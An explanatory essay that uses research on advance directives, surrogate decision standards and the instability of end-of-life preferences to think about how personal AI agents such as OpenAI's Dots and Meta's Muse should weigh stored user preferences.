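# What advance directive research teaches about AI agents acting on stored user preferences

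## Advance directives, surrogates and personal AI agents

An advance directive is a set of instructions that a person gives while able to make medical decisions, for use if they later cannot. American courts and legislatures began to give these instructions legal weight in the 1970s. Researchers have since studied how well the instructions work, and how well relatives decide when the instructions don't cover a situation. Similarly, consumer AI agents now store their users' preferences and use them to buy things, book travel and send messages, sometimes months after the user last mentioned the relevant preference.

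Two hypothetical cases show the similarity. A 74-year-old woman has had a stroke and cannot speak or understand questions. She has caught pneumonia, and her doctors need to know within the hour whether to put her on a ventilator, possibly for only a few days. Two years ago she signed a form refusing machines that would only prolong her dying. Her daughter has brought the form to the hospital.

Suppose an airline cancels a man's morning flight home while he is asleep. Last spring he told the AI agent that handles his travel to look for the cheapest fare and never to book him an overnight connection again. The cheapest seat left has an overnight connection. A direct flight costs $400 more and is filling up.

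### Capacity, directives and surrogates

Decision-making capacity is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision at a particular time. Doctors judge it separately for each decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* explains that some choices require a person to process far more complex information than others, so someone may lose the ability to make a hard medical decision and still manage everyday ones well. For example, a patient too confused to compare two cancer treatments may still know whom she wants at her bedside.

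While a patient has capacity, her doctors must ultimately defer to her about her own care. Once she loses it, a surrogate, chosen by her or by law, has to decide for her. Most American states have a default list of surrogates for patients who chose nobody, usually starting with the spouse, then adult children, parents and siblings.

An advance directive can name a surrogate, state treatment wishes in a living will, or do both. Some living wills are narrow, such as a request not to prolong life in a persistent vegetative state (a lasting condition in which the patient may open her eyes but shows no awareness). Others are sweeping. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a self-described fighter wants treatment to continue whatever happens. The woman with pneumonia left a living will but named nobody, so her daughter is her surrogate by law.

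Advance care planning is the process of thinking about, discussing and recording wishes for future care. A conversation at the kitchen table counts, even if nobody signs anything. Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues (2025) note in their review of the ethical literature, *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, that most people never write a directive, so such conversations are often all a surrogate has to go on.

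### The two standards and their order

American law offers surrogates two standards for making decisions. Under the substituted judgment standard, the surrogate should choose as the patient would have chosen in these circumstances if able. The daughter should therefore consider what her mother would say about this ventilator, for this infection, after this stroke, rather than what she would want for herself in her mother's place.

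The best interests standard tells the surrogate to choose what is best for the patient. In practice, courts and doctors have read it rather generically, asking what a reasonable person would want and looking to comfort, freedom from pain and the recovery of lost abilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this to the fact that people mostly use the standard when they know little about the patient. But the standard doesn't have to be read this way, since what is good for someone depends a good deal on what she cares about.

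The substituted judgment and best interests standards overlap. Refolo and colleagues point out that a surrogate has reason to give the patient's preferences considerable weight under either one, because preferences are also strong evidence of well-being. The standards lead to different decisions when a patient would have chosen something that most people think is bad for her. The textbook case is a Jehovah's Witness who would have refused a blood transfusion, where substituted judgment means withholding the transfusion and a generic reading of best interests means giving it.

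The usual order of priority for surrogates is this:

1. Follow the advance directive, if the patient left one that states her wishes.
2. Without one, use substituted judgment, working from what is known of the patient's past decisions and values.
3. If too little is known for that, or the patient never had capacity, use best interests.

Defenders of this order start from the fact that doctors must defer to patients who can still decide, even when they think a patient is choosing badly. Respect for her autonomy therefore already outranks concern for her welfare, and defenders see no reason for that to change when she loses capacity. Doctors and family can still respect her autonomy by carrying out the decision she made or by reconstructing the one she would have made. An infant has no earlier decisions to carry out or reconstruct, so only the best interests standard applies.

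The directive ranks first because it is usually the best evidence of what the patient would choose. In the encyclopedia's formulation, the surrogate honors it *as an aid to* substituted judgment. Occasionally the directive is more than evidence, because the patient foresaw the situation she is now in and decided about it. Philosophers call respect for such a decision precedent autonomy. The form the daughter holds does not clearly record such a decision. Her mother refused machines that would draw out her death, and she may or may not have had in mind a few days of ventilation for a treatable infection. The daughter has to work out what her mother would say, using the form as her best evidence.

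Philosophers dispute whether the order is right for patients who have lost capacity but clearly still want things, as many people with dementia do.

### How American law arrived at the order

The order is only about fifty years old. In 1975 Karen Ann Quinlan, aged 21, stopped breathing and fell into a persistent vegetative state. Her father asked the New Jersey courts for authority to have her respirator removed, and in 1976 the state's Supreme Court agreed. The judges held that Quinlan's right of privacy covered refusing treatment, and that her guardian and family could use their best judgment about whether she would have exercised that right. This was substituted judgment, though the court didn't call it that. Yet the judges gave almost no weight to what Quinlan had told her friends about such treatment, because they thought her remarks too remote and impersonal. Also in 1976, California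 passed the first American statute giving legal force to living wills.

New Jersey's Supreme Court took back its view of the friends' evidence in 1985, in *Conroy*. Claire Conroy was an 84-year-old nursing-home resident with severe dementia, awake but unable to communicate, and her nephew wanted her feeding tube removed. She died before the ruling, but the judges used her case to set out three tests for patients like her:

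- With clear evidence that the patient would have refused the treatment, a surrogate could stop it.
- With only some trustworthy evidence of that, the surrogate also had to find that the burdens of her continued life outweighed its benefits.
- With no such evidence, the burdens had to outweigh the benefits markedly, and the patient had to be in such severe and unavoidable pain that treating her would be inhumane.

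The less anyone knew about her wishes, the more the decision had to depend on her welfare. The judges also said that the weight of an earlier statement depends on its age, its consistency with other things the person said and did, how much thought went into it, how specific it was, and the person's maturity at the time. Those factors would be a reasonable starting point for designing an AI agent's memory.

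The US Supreme Court took up the question in 1990. Nancy Cruzan had been in a persistent vegetative state since a car crash in 1983, and her parents wanted to end her tube feeding. Missouri's Supreme Court required clear and convincing evidence that she would have agreed, and ruled that her remarks to a housemate did not meet that standard. The US Supreme Court upheld the requirement by five votes to four. It assumed that a competent person has a constitutional right to refuse such treatment, but held that a state need not accept a family's substituted judgment without strong proof of the patient's own wishes. Cruzan's parents later returned to a Missouri court with more witnesses and won. The 1990 ruling gave people who held firm views about their own dying a good reason to write them down.

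Congress also passed the Patient Self-Determination Act that year. It requires hospitals, nursing homes and other providers that take Medicare or Medicaid money to tell adult patients about their rights under state law to refuse treatment and make an advance directive, and to note in the medical record whether the patient has one. The Act left states to decide what standard surrogates must follow. In 1993 the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model statutes for states to adopt, included a standard in its Uniform Health-Care Decisions Act. Under it, a surrogate follows the patient's instructions and other known wishes, and otherwise decides in her best interest, taking her values into account. State laws still differ in the details.

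Quinlan and Cruzan were both unconscious, and this shaped the law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that directives and substituted judgment suit such patients best, because an unconscious person has no new interests that could conflict with her old ones. Conroy's case was harder because she was awake.

### Personal AI agents

A personal AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for a user, such as buying, booking or sending messages, across many sessions. Ortutay (2026) explains in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* that a chatbot can help someone draft an email, whereas an agent can in principle receive a colleague's message, work out what the user might want to say and send the reply.

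The other half of the definition, "across many sessions", matters more here. Developers have usually built agents to start each task afresh and discard what they picked up during it. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, describes agents that keep information instead. Such an agent's next action depends on what happened before the current request, whether or not the software runs continuously. The agent may hold the user's preferences, traces of earlier tasks, lessons from past mistakes, open commitments, login credentials, permissions, and triggers for acting unprompted.

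Agent memory here means the information about a user that an agent writes, updates and retrieves between sessions. Ding and colleagues observe that a stored preference can set the defaults of a tool call, the structured command through which an agent operates another service, without anyone noticing. Because the man in Lisbon once asked for cheap fares, his agent may sort every flight search by price, and he would see only the results.

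Preferences and permissions serve different purposes in a personal AI agent, much like the two parts of an advance directive. A note that the user hates overnight connections resembles an instruction in a living will. A standing permission to spend money on his card is closer to the appointment of a surrogate, since it establishes who may act but not what he would want.

OpenAI's Dots are one current example. The company launched them in September 2026 for subscribers paying at least $100 a month and opened them to its $20 tier on December 2. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, a Dot can browse the web, send email and make purchases on its own initiative, depending on which accounts the user has connected. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* listed travel arrangements among the tasks at the launch.

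A Dot starts with context from ChatGPT's memory and adapts to the way the user works, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved notes, the user's standing instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail as sources that memory can draw on. The user wrote some of this down deliberately, as in a living will, but mentioned much of it in passing.

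A Dot takes some steps without a fresh instruction but needs the user's approval for others. In the examples in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a Dot detects an unexpected rise in the user's internet bill and looks for a better deal. It also finds that a television the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper and checks the store's price-match policy, but it files the refund request only after the user approves. American subscribers can approve a Dot's purchases through ChatGPT Wallet (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*).

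Users can change which actions need their approval. For ChatGPT's connected apps in general, OpenAI offers an "Always allow" setting on eligible personal accounts, which lets supported actions run without repeated prompts, though riskier ones may still need confirmation. These are the company's own descriptions. *OpenAI's Dots* offers a little first-hand evidence from Voorhees, who used a Dot for a few days after the launch. It began with no access to his other tools and requested it as tasks required, at a pace he found natural. Within those few days, he also grew comfortable letting it do more.

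Meta launched its agent, Muse, in the United States three weeks before Dots. Users message it in its own app or in WhatsApp, and it keeps working after they close the app. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse*, it can make suggestions unprompted and act on details users mentioned only once. It might turn a saved recipe video into a grocery list, or consider friends' dietary restrictions before sending dinner invitations. Muse checks with the user before sensitive actions such as sending an email or making a purchase. Users can inspect a log of what it has done and plans to do, and can tell it to forget particular things.

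If both products work as their makers describe, Muse would find the man in Lisbon a flight and then wait for his approval while the seats sold. A Dot might also wait, depending on whether he had authorized it to pay.

### The problem they share

The daughter and the travel agent are both acting on earlier evidence about a person, and both must estimate what that person wants now. Two terms distinguish the evidence from the estimate. A recorded preference is one that a person stated earlier and that is stored in a directive or in an agent's memory, with its date and context if anyone kept them. An inferred present wish is an estimate, by a person or a system, of what someone wants now.

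The two can differ even when the record is accurate. The woman signed her form before the stroke, when she was perhaps not thinking about pneumonia or a short spell on a ventilator. The man ruled out overnight connections after a bad night in an airport, when he had no particular fare to consider. Both meant what they said, but they weren't answering the question that has now come up.

Substituted judgment fairly describes what the man would want from his agent, which is to make the choice he would make if he were awake and looking at tonight's flights. The medical order of priority also roughly carries over. The agent could follow his stored instructions where they cover the case, infer his preferences from past trips where they don't, and fall back on what suits most travelers if it had nothing else. The first step fails in Lisbon because his two instructions point to different flights.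 The agent can guess which one he cares about more or wake him and ask, while the daughter can only guess.

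## Why written directives often fail to guide care

The daughter is luckier than most surrogates, because her mother completed a form and it reached the hospital. *Enough* (Fagerlin and Schneider, 2004) lists the conditions for a living will to work. A person must complete one, know what treatment she will want, and state it clearly. The document must then reach the people deciding for her, who must understand and follow it. The paper reviews the evidence on each condition and concludes that living wills meet none of them and probably never will.

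"Enough: The Failure of the Living Will" opposed the campaign to get every adult to sign one. It allowed that a living will might be worth recommending to a patient who faces a definite crisis soon and has strong, specific views about it, and it favored documents that only name a surrogate. Still, if each of the five conditions a living will depends on held 70% of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold only about 17% of the time.

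### Completing a form and knowing what to put in it

Roughly 18% of Americans had a living will when Fagerlin and Schneider wrote. In one study they cite, all the dialysis patients thought living wills were a good idea, but only 35% had one. Some people procrastinate, and others think living wills are for the old and sick. But many would rather leave the decisions to people they trust, and not having a living will does them no harm. In two large studies, 71% and 78% of patients wanted their family and doctor to make the final decision about resuscitation rather than have their own preferences expressly followed.

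People near the end of life are more likely to have completed a directive. In *Advance directives and outcomes of surrogate decision making before death*, Silveira, Kim and Langa (2010) studied 3,746 people aged 60 or over who died between 2000 and 2006. About 30% needed a medical decision when they lacked the capacity to make it, and two thirds of those people had an advance directive of some kind. But this varies by illness. Most of the dialysis patients surveyed in *Value Placed on Comfort vs Life Prolongation* (2023) had not documented their treatment preferences.

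People who do fill in a form often know little about what they are accepting or refusing. Even after two recent referendums on assisted suicide, only 46% of Oregon's citizens knew that patients may legally withdraw life-sustaining treatment. Doctors could help, but when James Tulsky and colleagues taped experienced clinicians discussing directives with their patients, the median conversation lasted 5.6 minutes, and the patient spoke for 1.7 of them. Fagerlin and Schneider, who describe the study, report that doctors asked what patients would want if they became "very, very sick", and mostly described either hopeless cases or very hopeful ones, rather than cases in between, such as a treatable infection after a disabling stroke.

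The way a treatment is described also changes whether people want it. Among 201 elderly people, 12% wanted a treatment when researchers described it negatively, 18% when they used the wording of a directive already in use, and 30% when they described it positively. Over three quarters changed their minds at least once when only the description had changed. Almost a third of preferences about life-sustaining treatment also changed over periods as short as two years.

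Careful thought may not fix this. *Intuitive vs Deliberative Approaches to Making Decisions About Life Support* (2019) reports a randomized trial in which researchers encouraged some seriously ill hospital patients to deliberate and made others answer intuitively. The two groups' choices did not differ across four scenarios. Perhaps intuitive answers already reflect people's values, or perhaps no amount of thinking makes up for never having been on a ventilator. The trial does not show which explanation is right.

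### Whether the form produces the choice

*Default Options In Advance Directives Influence How Patients Set Goals* (Halpern, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2013) tested whether a form's default options affect patients' choices. The study recruited 132 outpatients aged 50 or older who had incurable chest diseases and no existing directive, and randomly gave each of them one of three real, legally valid forms. Every form offered the same options: an overall goal of either extending life or minimizing pain and suffering, and a yes or no to each of five life-sustaining interventions.

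The forms differed only in what the researchers had marked beforehand. One was marked for comfort and against the interventions, another was marked for life extension and all the interventions, and the third was blank. Patients could reject a marked option by crossing it out and initialing another.

| Form | Chose comfort as overall goal | Refused a feeding tube | Refused CPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort marked in advance | 77% | 54% | 42% |
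| Nothing marked | 61% | 45% | 32% |
| Life extension marked in advance | 43% | 26% | 20% |

These figures cover the 94 patients in the main analysis, all of whom returned a completed form. If the groups were otherwise alike, the default marks determined the recorded goal for about a third of patients (77% minus 43%). Yet 43% of the people given the life-extension form rejected its default, so many patients did have a preference strong enough to override it.

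An investigator then phoned the patients, explained the experiment, read their choices back and offered to change them. Only two of the 95 who had returned forms wanted to reconsider, and neither changed a treatment choice. Halpern and colleagues take this as a sign that many seriously ill people have no deep-seated preferences about end-of-life care. That may be right, but some patients may have decided a change wasn't worth the trouble because a valid form needed two witnesses or a notary.

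Other studies have found the same effect. Halpern's larger trial, *Effect of default options in advance directives on hospital-free days* (2020), enrolled 515 patients. Among those who returned valid forms, 64% chose comfort when it was the default, 50% when nothing was marked and 38% when life extension was the default. In *Structuring healthcare advance directives*, a study of Chinese patients with advanced cancer, 33% chose comfort when it was the default and 16% chose it on a comparable form with no default. Far fewer patients chose comfort in the Chinese study than in Pennsylvania, but the default still doubled the share.

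### Stating the choice, finding the document and following it

When Schneider asked people what their living wills said, the most common answer, in full, was "It says I don't want to be a vegetable."

The earliest living wills expressed general wishes in general terms, which left doctors unsure what to do. Drafters then wrote detailed questionnaires, but people had to answer more questions than they could understand. Next came the "values history", which records a patient's broad beliefs so that others can infer specific choices from them. Fagerlin and Schneider doubt that anyone can infer a decision about a feeding tube from such platitudes. They compare writing a directive to drafting a statute, where the author has to settle on a rule, imagine every case it might cover, and find words that fit only those cases, though legislators can at least rely on courts to interpret the result.

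Many directives also never reach the clinicians treating the patient. About 62% of patients don't give their living will to their doctor. Researchers reviewed the hospital charts of 182 patients with living wills and found accurate information about the directive in 26% and the form itself in 16%. In another study, 35% of nursing-home residents transferred to a hospital had their living wills with them. This is surely the easiest failure for software to fix, since an agent can search its memory quickly.

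Having a written directive doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it. A quarter of patients in one study received care inconsistent with their living wills. Joan Teno and colleagues saw no evidence that doctors were simply overriding directives. The documents were vague, relatives were absent or overwhelmed, and nobody thought it was time to apply the directive until the patient was "absolutely, hopelessly ill". That point is hard to recognize. On the day before death, the median patient with heart failure still has an estimated 50% chance of living six more months. By the time everyone agrees that a patient is dying, further treatment often looks pointless whether or not she left instructions.

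The woman with pneumonia has exactly this problem, because her refusal takes effect only if somebody decides that she is dying.

Even when a surrogate is at the bedside, hospital defaults can also lead to care that conflicts with the surrogate's goals. Comer, Hickman and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of Discordance Between Surrogate Care Goals and Medical Treatment*, followed 363 hospital patients who lacked capacity. They asked each surrogate to name the best goal of care, then checked the medical record. In 47% of cases, the patient had received at least one treatment or order that conflicted with that goal. The conflict was usually a "full code" order, which tells staff to attempt resuscitation if the heart stops. Hospital policy assumed full code unless someone wrote a different order. The figure fell to 17% when the researchers counted only intensive care, ventilation, surgery and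 actual resuscitation.

### The SUPPORT trial

The Study to Understand Prognoses and Preferences for Outcomes and Risks of Treatments (SUPPORT) was an expensive attempt to improve end-of-life decisions in five American teaching hospitals. *A controlled trial to improve care for seriously ill hospitalized patients* (Connors, Dawson and colleagues, 1995) reports that the study began by observing 4,301 patients with life-threatening diagnoses over two years. Nearly half died within six months. Only 47% of doctors knew when their patients wanted to avoid CPR. Doctors wrote 46% of do-not-resuscitate orders within two days of the patient's death.

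The researchers then ran a two-year controlled trial with another 4,804 patients, randomizing groups of doctors by specialty. Doctors in the intervention group received estimates of each patient's chance of surviving up to six months, likely outcome of CPR, and expected disability at two months. A trained nurse met repeatedly with patients, families and staff to draw out preferences, explain the prognosis and help with planning.

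The program produced no clear improvement. In the intervention group, 40% of patients discussed CPR preferences with a doctor, compared with 37% of controls. The program did not change when doctors wrote do-not-resuscitate orders, how long patients spent in intensive care, on ventilators or in a coma before death, how much pain they reported, or what hospital resources they used. The trial was big enough to rule out large effects on most of these outcomes. Doctors' knowledge of patients' wishes might have improved modestly, since the 95% confidence interval ran from 1% worse to 49% better.

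SUPPORT is good evidence against that program, but much weaker evidence about what conversations between patients and doctors can achieve, because the nurses hardly increased the number of conversations. *Ineffectiveness of the SUPPORT Intervention* lists eleven possible explanations for the result. One is that doctors too readily ignored the nurses. Another is that it was a mistake to try to improve hospital care by improving individual patients' decisions.

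### The dispute over advance care planning

Morrison, Meier and Arnold (2021), three prominent palliative care specialists, argue in *What's Wrong With Advance Care Planning?* that advance care planning has failed, despite 25 years of studies with various methods and large groups of patients. They cite an overview of 80 systematic reviews and a later review of 62 high-quality articles, neither of which found that planning led to goal-concordant care (care that fits the patient's goals). They also cite five large randomized trials, ranging from 282 patients with heart failure to 12,479 nursing-home residents, that found no meaningful differences in health care use, quality of life or goal-concordant care.

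They also think planning can do harm. It takes money and attention from other kinds of care, and patients leave planning sessions with serious misconceptions about life support. In overwhelmed hospitals during the COVID-19 pandemic, staff made treatment decisions from written directives instead of talking to patients or their surrogates.

One of the five trials, Halpern's 515-patient trial of default options, supports the argument less well than suggested. All five are described as comparing planning with usual care, but every group in Halpern's trial received a directive to complete. The trial tested whether different forms led to different outcomes. They didn't, which is hardly surprising. Counting everyone assigned a form, 34% of the comfort-default group and 22% of the life-extension group chose comfort care, so most patients' care would have been the same even if doctors had followed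 every directive perfectly.

The best evidence that planning can guide care comes from *The impact of advance care planning on end of life care* (Detering, Hancock and colleagues, 2010), a randomized trial in Melbourne. It assigned 309 hospital patients aged 80 or over to usual care or to planning with a trained facilitator, usually a nurse. Within six months, 56 of them had died. Doctors had known and followed the wishes of 25 of the 29 who died in the planning group, compared with 8 of the 27 who died in the usual-care group. Bereaved relatives in the planning group also had less stress, anxiety and depression.

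Most of that gain came from finding out what patients wanted. Their wishes were unknown in 3 cases in the planning group and 17 in the control group. When doctors knew a patient's wishes, they followed them in 33 of 36 cases across both groups. But a control patient whose wishes nobody recorded counted as a failure even if he got the treatment he would have chosen. The trial was also small, and two of the researchers who designed it judged whether doctors had complied.

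The Melbourne program involved much more than a form. Facilitators spent a median of an hour with each patient over one to three meetings, relatives joined 72% of the discussions, and staff filed the results where doctors would see them. Detering and colleagues say that SUPPORT lacked four of the five elements they consider essential. They agree with the critics that documents alone probably won't improve care. The deaths in their study also occurred within six months of planning, which left less time for papers to go missing or patients to change their minds.

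Some of the disagreement also comes from what researchers measure. Many trials average days in the hospital over everyone enrolled. But a directive only applies once a patient loses capacity and faces a decision, which happened to about 30% of the people in Silveira and colleagues' study. Directives that work should also lead to more treatment for some patients and less for others, so their effects can cancel out in the average.

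Goal-concordant care is a better target, but nobody has found a good way to measure it. *Patient-reported receipt of goal-concordant care among seriously ill outpatients* (Modes, 2020) reviews the options. Bereaved relatives may misremember, or may never have known what the patient wanted. Researchers can compare directives with medical records, but directives are vague and goals change. Modes instead analyzed answers from 405 patients who had said whether they would put longer life or relief from pain first, and which of these their current care was pursuing. The two answers matched for 86% of patients who wanted longer life but only 51% of those who wanted relief, probably because medicine prolongs life by default, so people who want that get it even when nobody has asked them. If so, planning has most to offer the people who want something else, and a trial that combines the two groups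 will understate the benefit to them. However, asking patients directly leaves out those who can no longer answer.

Directives appear more effective in observational studies than in randomized trials. Halpern and colleagues cite several observational studies, including one by Silveira and colleagues, that found patients with directives were less likely to die in a hospital and more likely to receive the care they preferred. But people who complete directives may differ from those who don't, such as by having firmer views or relatives more willing to argue with a doctor. Randomized trials avoid this problem, so they deserve more weight on whether planning improves care.

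Montgomery, Hickman and colleagues defend advance care planning in *Response to Morrison, Advance Directives/Care Planning*. They write that they were at least as disappointed as Morrison with the state of the research, but that he drew the wrong conclusion from it in an earlier editorial. *The Death of Advance Care Planning is Greatly Exaggerated*, from the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, argues that abandoning planning would sacrifice significant benefits. The evidence seems strong enough to reject mass form-filling as a way to improve care, but it does not rule out intensive programs like Melbourne's, which need larger trials with independent judges.

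### Preparing people for the decision

The two camps are closer than the titles of their papers suggest. In 2010, the physicians Rebecca Sudore and Terri Fried had proposed that planning should prepare patients and surrogates to make good decisions with doctors when the time comes, rather than try to settle treatment choices years ahead. A patient would choose a surrogate who accepts the role, talk about what matters to her, and revisit the subject as her health changes. She would also say how far her surrogate may depart from her stated wishes. A directive would still be useful as one piece of evidence among several.

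This puts off the hardest part until someone knows the diagnosis and the options. It also relies more on the surrogate, who may be frightened or hard to reach. Halpern and colleagues also argue that structured conversations may be best for families with skilled doctors and some experience of planning, but that it is uncertain whether they would work for everyone else. A better form, they argue, could reach almost anybody.

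Sudore later joined other trial researchers in a reply to Morrison, Meier and Arnold. According to UCSF's *Dr. Sudore and ACP Trialist Group published a Response in JAMA Viewpoint*, they identified preparing people for communication and medical decisions as an area of agreement in the field. The critics themselves want people to appoint a trusted surrogate in advance, and they want research on preparing families for discussions about actual decisions. The open question is how much of that preparation should happen before anyone is seriously ill.

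### What a usable record contains

A surrogate still needs something to work from, and so does an AI agent. The failures above suggest five things that a record of someone's wishes should contain:

- The choice, in words specific enough to act on. "I don't want to be a vegetable" leaves a doctor with no instruction about antibiotics.
- The reason for it, so that whoever reads the record can apply it to a situation the person didn't foresee.
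- The circumstances it covers, including who decides that they have arrived and how.
- The date, because preferences change and an old record deserves more checking.
- Whether the person actively chose it or left it at a default. On the comfort form in the 2013 trial, an X could represent a firm conviction or a box that the patient hadn't bothered to cross out.

The mother's form gives a choice and a date but no reason, and it is vague about the circumstances. If she had added that she dreaded lingering for months on machines, her daughter would have a decent argument for trying the ventilator briefly. If she had instead written that she did not want to live unable to speak, her daughter would have an argument against trying it.

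The man's travel agent needs the same details. Suppose he asked for the cheapest fares because he was paying for his own trips last spring, and his employer is paying for this one. An agent that stored only "prefers cheapest fare" would have no record of his reason, so it could wrongly apply the instruction to this trip. If an app had set "cheapest" by default when he signed up, the agent should give that setting much less weight than his request never to spend another night in an airport.

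## How often stated preferences change, and why

The woman with pneumonia signed her form two years before her stroke, and her daughter needs to know how likely a wish about a ventilator is to change in that time. Researchers have studied this by asking people the same questions at least twice and comparing the answers. Preference instability means a change in a person's stated preference between one assessment and a later one.

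The two main reviews of this research seem to contradict each other. *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues, 2014) found 59 studies that followed people over time, 24 of which gave enough data to calculate how stable preferences were. In 17 of those 24, more than 70% of preferences were stable. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 newer studies with 5,711 patients and concluded that preferences are unstable. In 10 of the 25, at least half the patients changed a goal or preference.

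### Why the reviews disagree

Illness does not seem to explain why Murali and colleagues found less stability than the 2014 review by Auriemma and colleagues. Murali and colleagues included only studies of seriously ill people, and 13 of the 25 dealt mainly with cancer, whereas the 2014 review also covered older people without serious illness. But Auriemma and colleagues found that inpatients and seriously ill outpatients had more stable preferences than older adults without serious illness, so a review limited to the seriously ill should have found more stability.

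The studies' different definitions of stability explain more of the gap between their results. Auriemma and colleagues accepted either the share of people whose preferences stayed the same or the share of all preferences that stayed the same. Murali and colleagues counted patients, and classed a patient as unstable after a single change. Suppose patients answer the same ten questions twice, and each answer independently has a 90% chance of staying the same. About 90% of the preferences will be stable, but about 65% of the patients will have changed at least one.

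Where a study reported several rates of change, Murali and colleagues used the highest, which biased the 2025 figures upward. A few studies had the opposite bias because they counted patients who dropped out as stable.

The newer studies also asked people about their preferences more often. Murali and colleagues note that earlier reviews relied on studies with only two assessments, a short time apart, whereas 12 of the 25 studies in their review had more than two, and some had as many as seven. They cite a Canadian study that assessed heart failure patients twice over six years and found that fewer than a quarter changed their goals. Researchers who asked terminally ill patients about their will to live every 12 hours found that it fluctuated with the patients' health and mood.

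The same result can make preferences sound stable or unstable. A later review, *Preferences for life-sustaining treatments and advance directives among heart failure patients*, describes the Canadian study as finding considerable shifts in preferences. Similarly, the 2025 review's main result means that in the other 15 studies, most patients never changed their preferences.

### What happens when researchers keep asking

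The share of people who have changed a preference at least once can only rise as researchers ask again, even if people switch at a constant rate. Suppose 20% of patients switch between each assessment and the next, regardless of whether they switched before. After two assessments, 20% have changed. After four, the probability that a patient has gone through all three intervals without switching is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, so 49% have changed at least once. After seven, 74% have.

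In the 15 studies that the 2025 review rated as good, the share of patients who changed their preferences also rose with the number of assessments, by 7 percentage points for each additional one (95% confidence interval 2 to 12). In the calculation above, going from two assessments to seven adds 54 points, or about 11 per assessment. That is higher than 7 but inside the interval, so repeated asking could account for the whole trend. We would also expect a figure below 11 if some patients never change and others change repeatedly, because repeat changers count only once. Murali and colleagues call their regression exploratory because it rests on so few studies.

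Assuming that patients change their minds independently from month to month is crude, but it fits at least one study well. *The stability of treatment preferences among patients with advanced cancer* (Jabbarian, Maciejewski and colleagues, 2019) followed 104 American patients whose oncologists expected them to live six months or less. Interviewers asked whether they preferred treatment that extended life as much as possible, even if it meant more pain, or care that relieved pain as much as possible, even if it meant a shorter life. After a month, 19% gave a different answer. The researchers reached 74 of the patients for a second month and 44 for a third. If 19% of the patients reached each month had switched, independently of their earlier changes, about 37 of the 104 would have changed their answer at least once, compared with the 33 who did.

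One of these patients chose comfort, then longer life, then comfort, then longer life. Although the patient's answer changed at every later interview, a form recording the first answer would still have been correct at one of the three. A surrogate needs to know how often an old answer matches the present one, and the share of people who ever changed their answer overstates how often the two differ.

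### Telling a change of mind from a stray answer

People can also give different answers without changing their minds. They may be nearly indifferent between the options, misunderstand the question or tick the wrong box. If patients with a settled preference between two options each gave the wrong answer about 11% of the time, at random, about 20% of them would give different answers when asked twice, the same result as if 20% had changed their minds.

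The table compares these patients with patients who really do switch, with a 20% chance in each interval.

| Assessments | Changed at least once: real switching | Changed at least once: random error | Last answer differs from first: real switching | Last answer differs from first: random error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 4 | 49% | 38% | 39% | 20% |
| 7 | 74% | 57% | 48% | 20% |

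Random error alone makes more than half of these patients look unstable after seven assessments. Researchers can distinguish it from real switching by comparing the first answer with the last. Real switching makes answers less reliable as they age, whereas random error leaves an answer from two years ago as reliable as one from last week.

The evidence is mixed on whether preferences change more as more time passes. *Elderly people's decisions about end-of-life medical treatment may change over time*, a US government summary of research by Lockhart, Ditto and colleagues, reports that older adults' judgments became less stable as the time between interviews grew, which suggests real change. But in the 2025 review, longer studies did not find more change. The estimated effect of an extra year of follow-up was close to zero, with a range from about 7 points less change to 8 points more. This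 may be because much of the instability was random error or passing moods, though differences between the studies could also have hidden a real trend.

Researchers have other ways to separate the two. They can ask again within a day or so, when little has happened, to measure how often answers vary anyway. They can also ignore small movements on a scale, or ask people for their reasons. In *Same, same, but different*, Eneslätt, Helgesson and Tishelman (2021) asked older people living at home for their reasons, and found that some changed their choices but not their reasoning, while others changed their reasoning but not their choices. Some people in the first group may have been choosing between two options that suited their values about equally well.

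When someone has really changed their mind, their new answer should replace the old one. But if most of the variation in their answers is random, several answers together are a better guide than the latest. For example, an AI agent that rewrites a user's travel preferences after one unusual booking could make its memory less accurate.

### Where preferences held and where they didn't

Some groups' preferences have been very stable. *Stability over time in the preferences of older persons for life-sustaining treatment* (2013) reports on 85 people aged 65 or over at primary care centers in Granada, Spain. They said whether they would want treatment in six illness scenarios, then answered the same questionnaire 18 months later, and 86% did not change their preferences. This is one of the more relevant results for the daughter because the interval is close to two years, but her mother's situation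 has changed far more than most of theirs probably did.

The preferences of people who have advance directives seem even more stable. *Stability of end-of-life preferences in relation to health status and life-events* (van Wijmen, Pasman and colleagues, 2018) followed 5,726 Dutch people with directives for six years, using a questionnaire every 18 months. Participants were members of a right-to-die association or of a Christian patients' association, whose directive rejects both futile treatment and euthanasia. In each round, about 97% to 98% of members who had been through a life event, such as an illness, a bereavement or the birth of a grandchild, said their views about the end of life were the same or had become stronger.

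That figure is remarkable for two groups with opposite views, but there are reasons to discount it. Only 7% of Dutch people own a directive, and those who join an association to get one probably have unusually firm convictions. The question was also general, and someone can still believe in a natural death after changing her mind about a feeding tube. Most importantly, Van Wijmen and colleagues relied on participants' own judgment of whether they had changed and did not compare their old and new answers. The researchers acknowledge that this may overstate stability. They also had no data on the participants' last days, and they cite research in which 37% of patients changed their instructions about resuscitation near the end of life.

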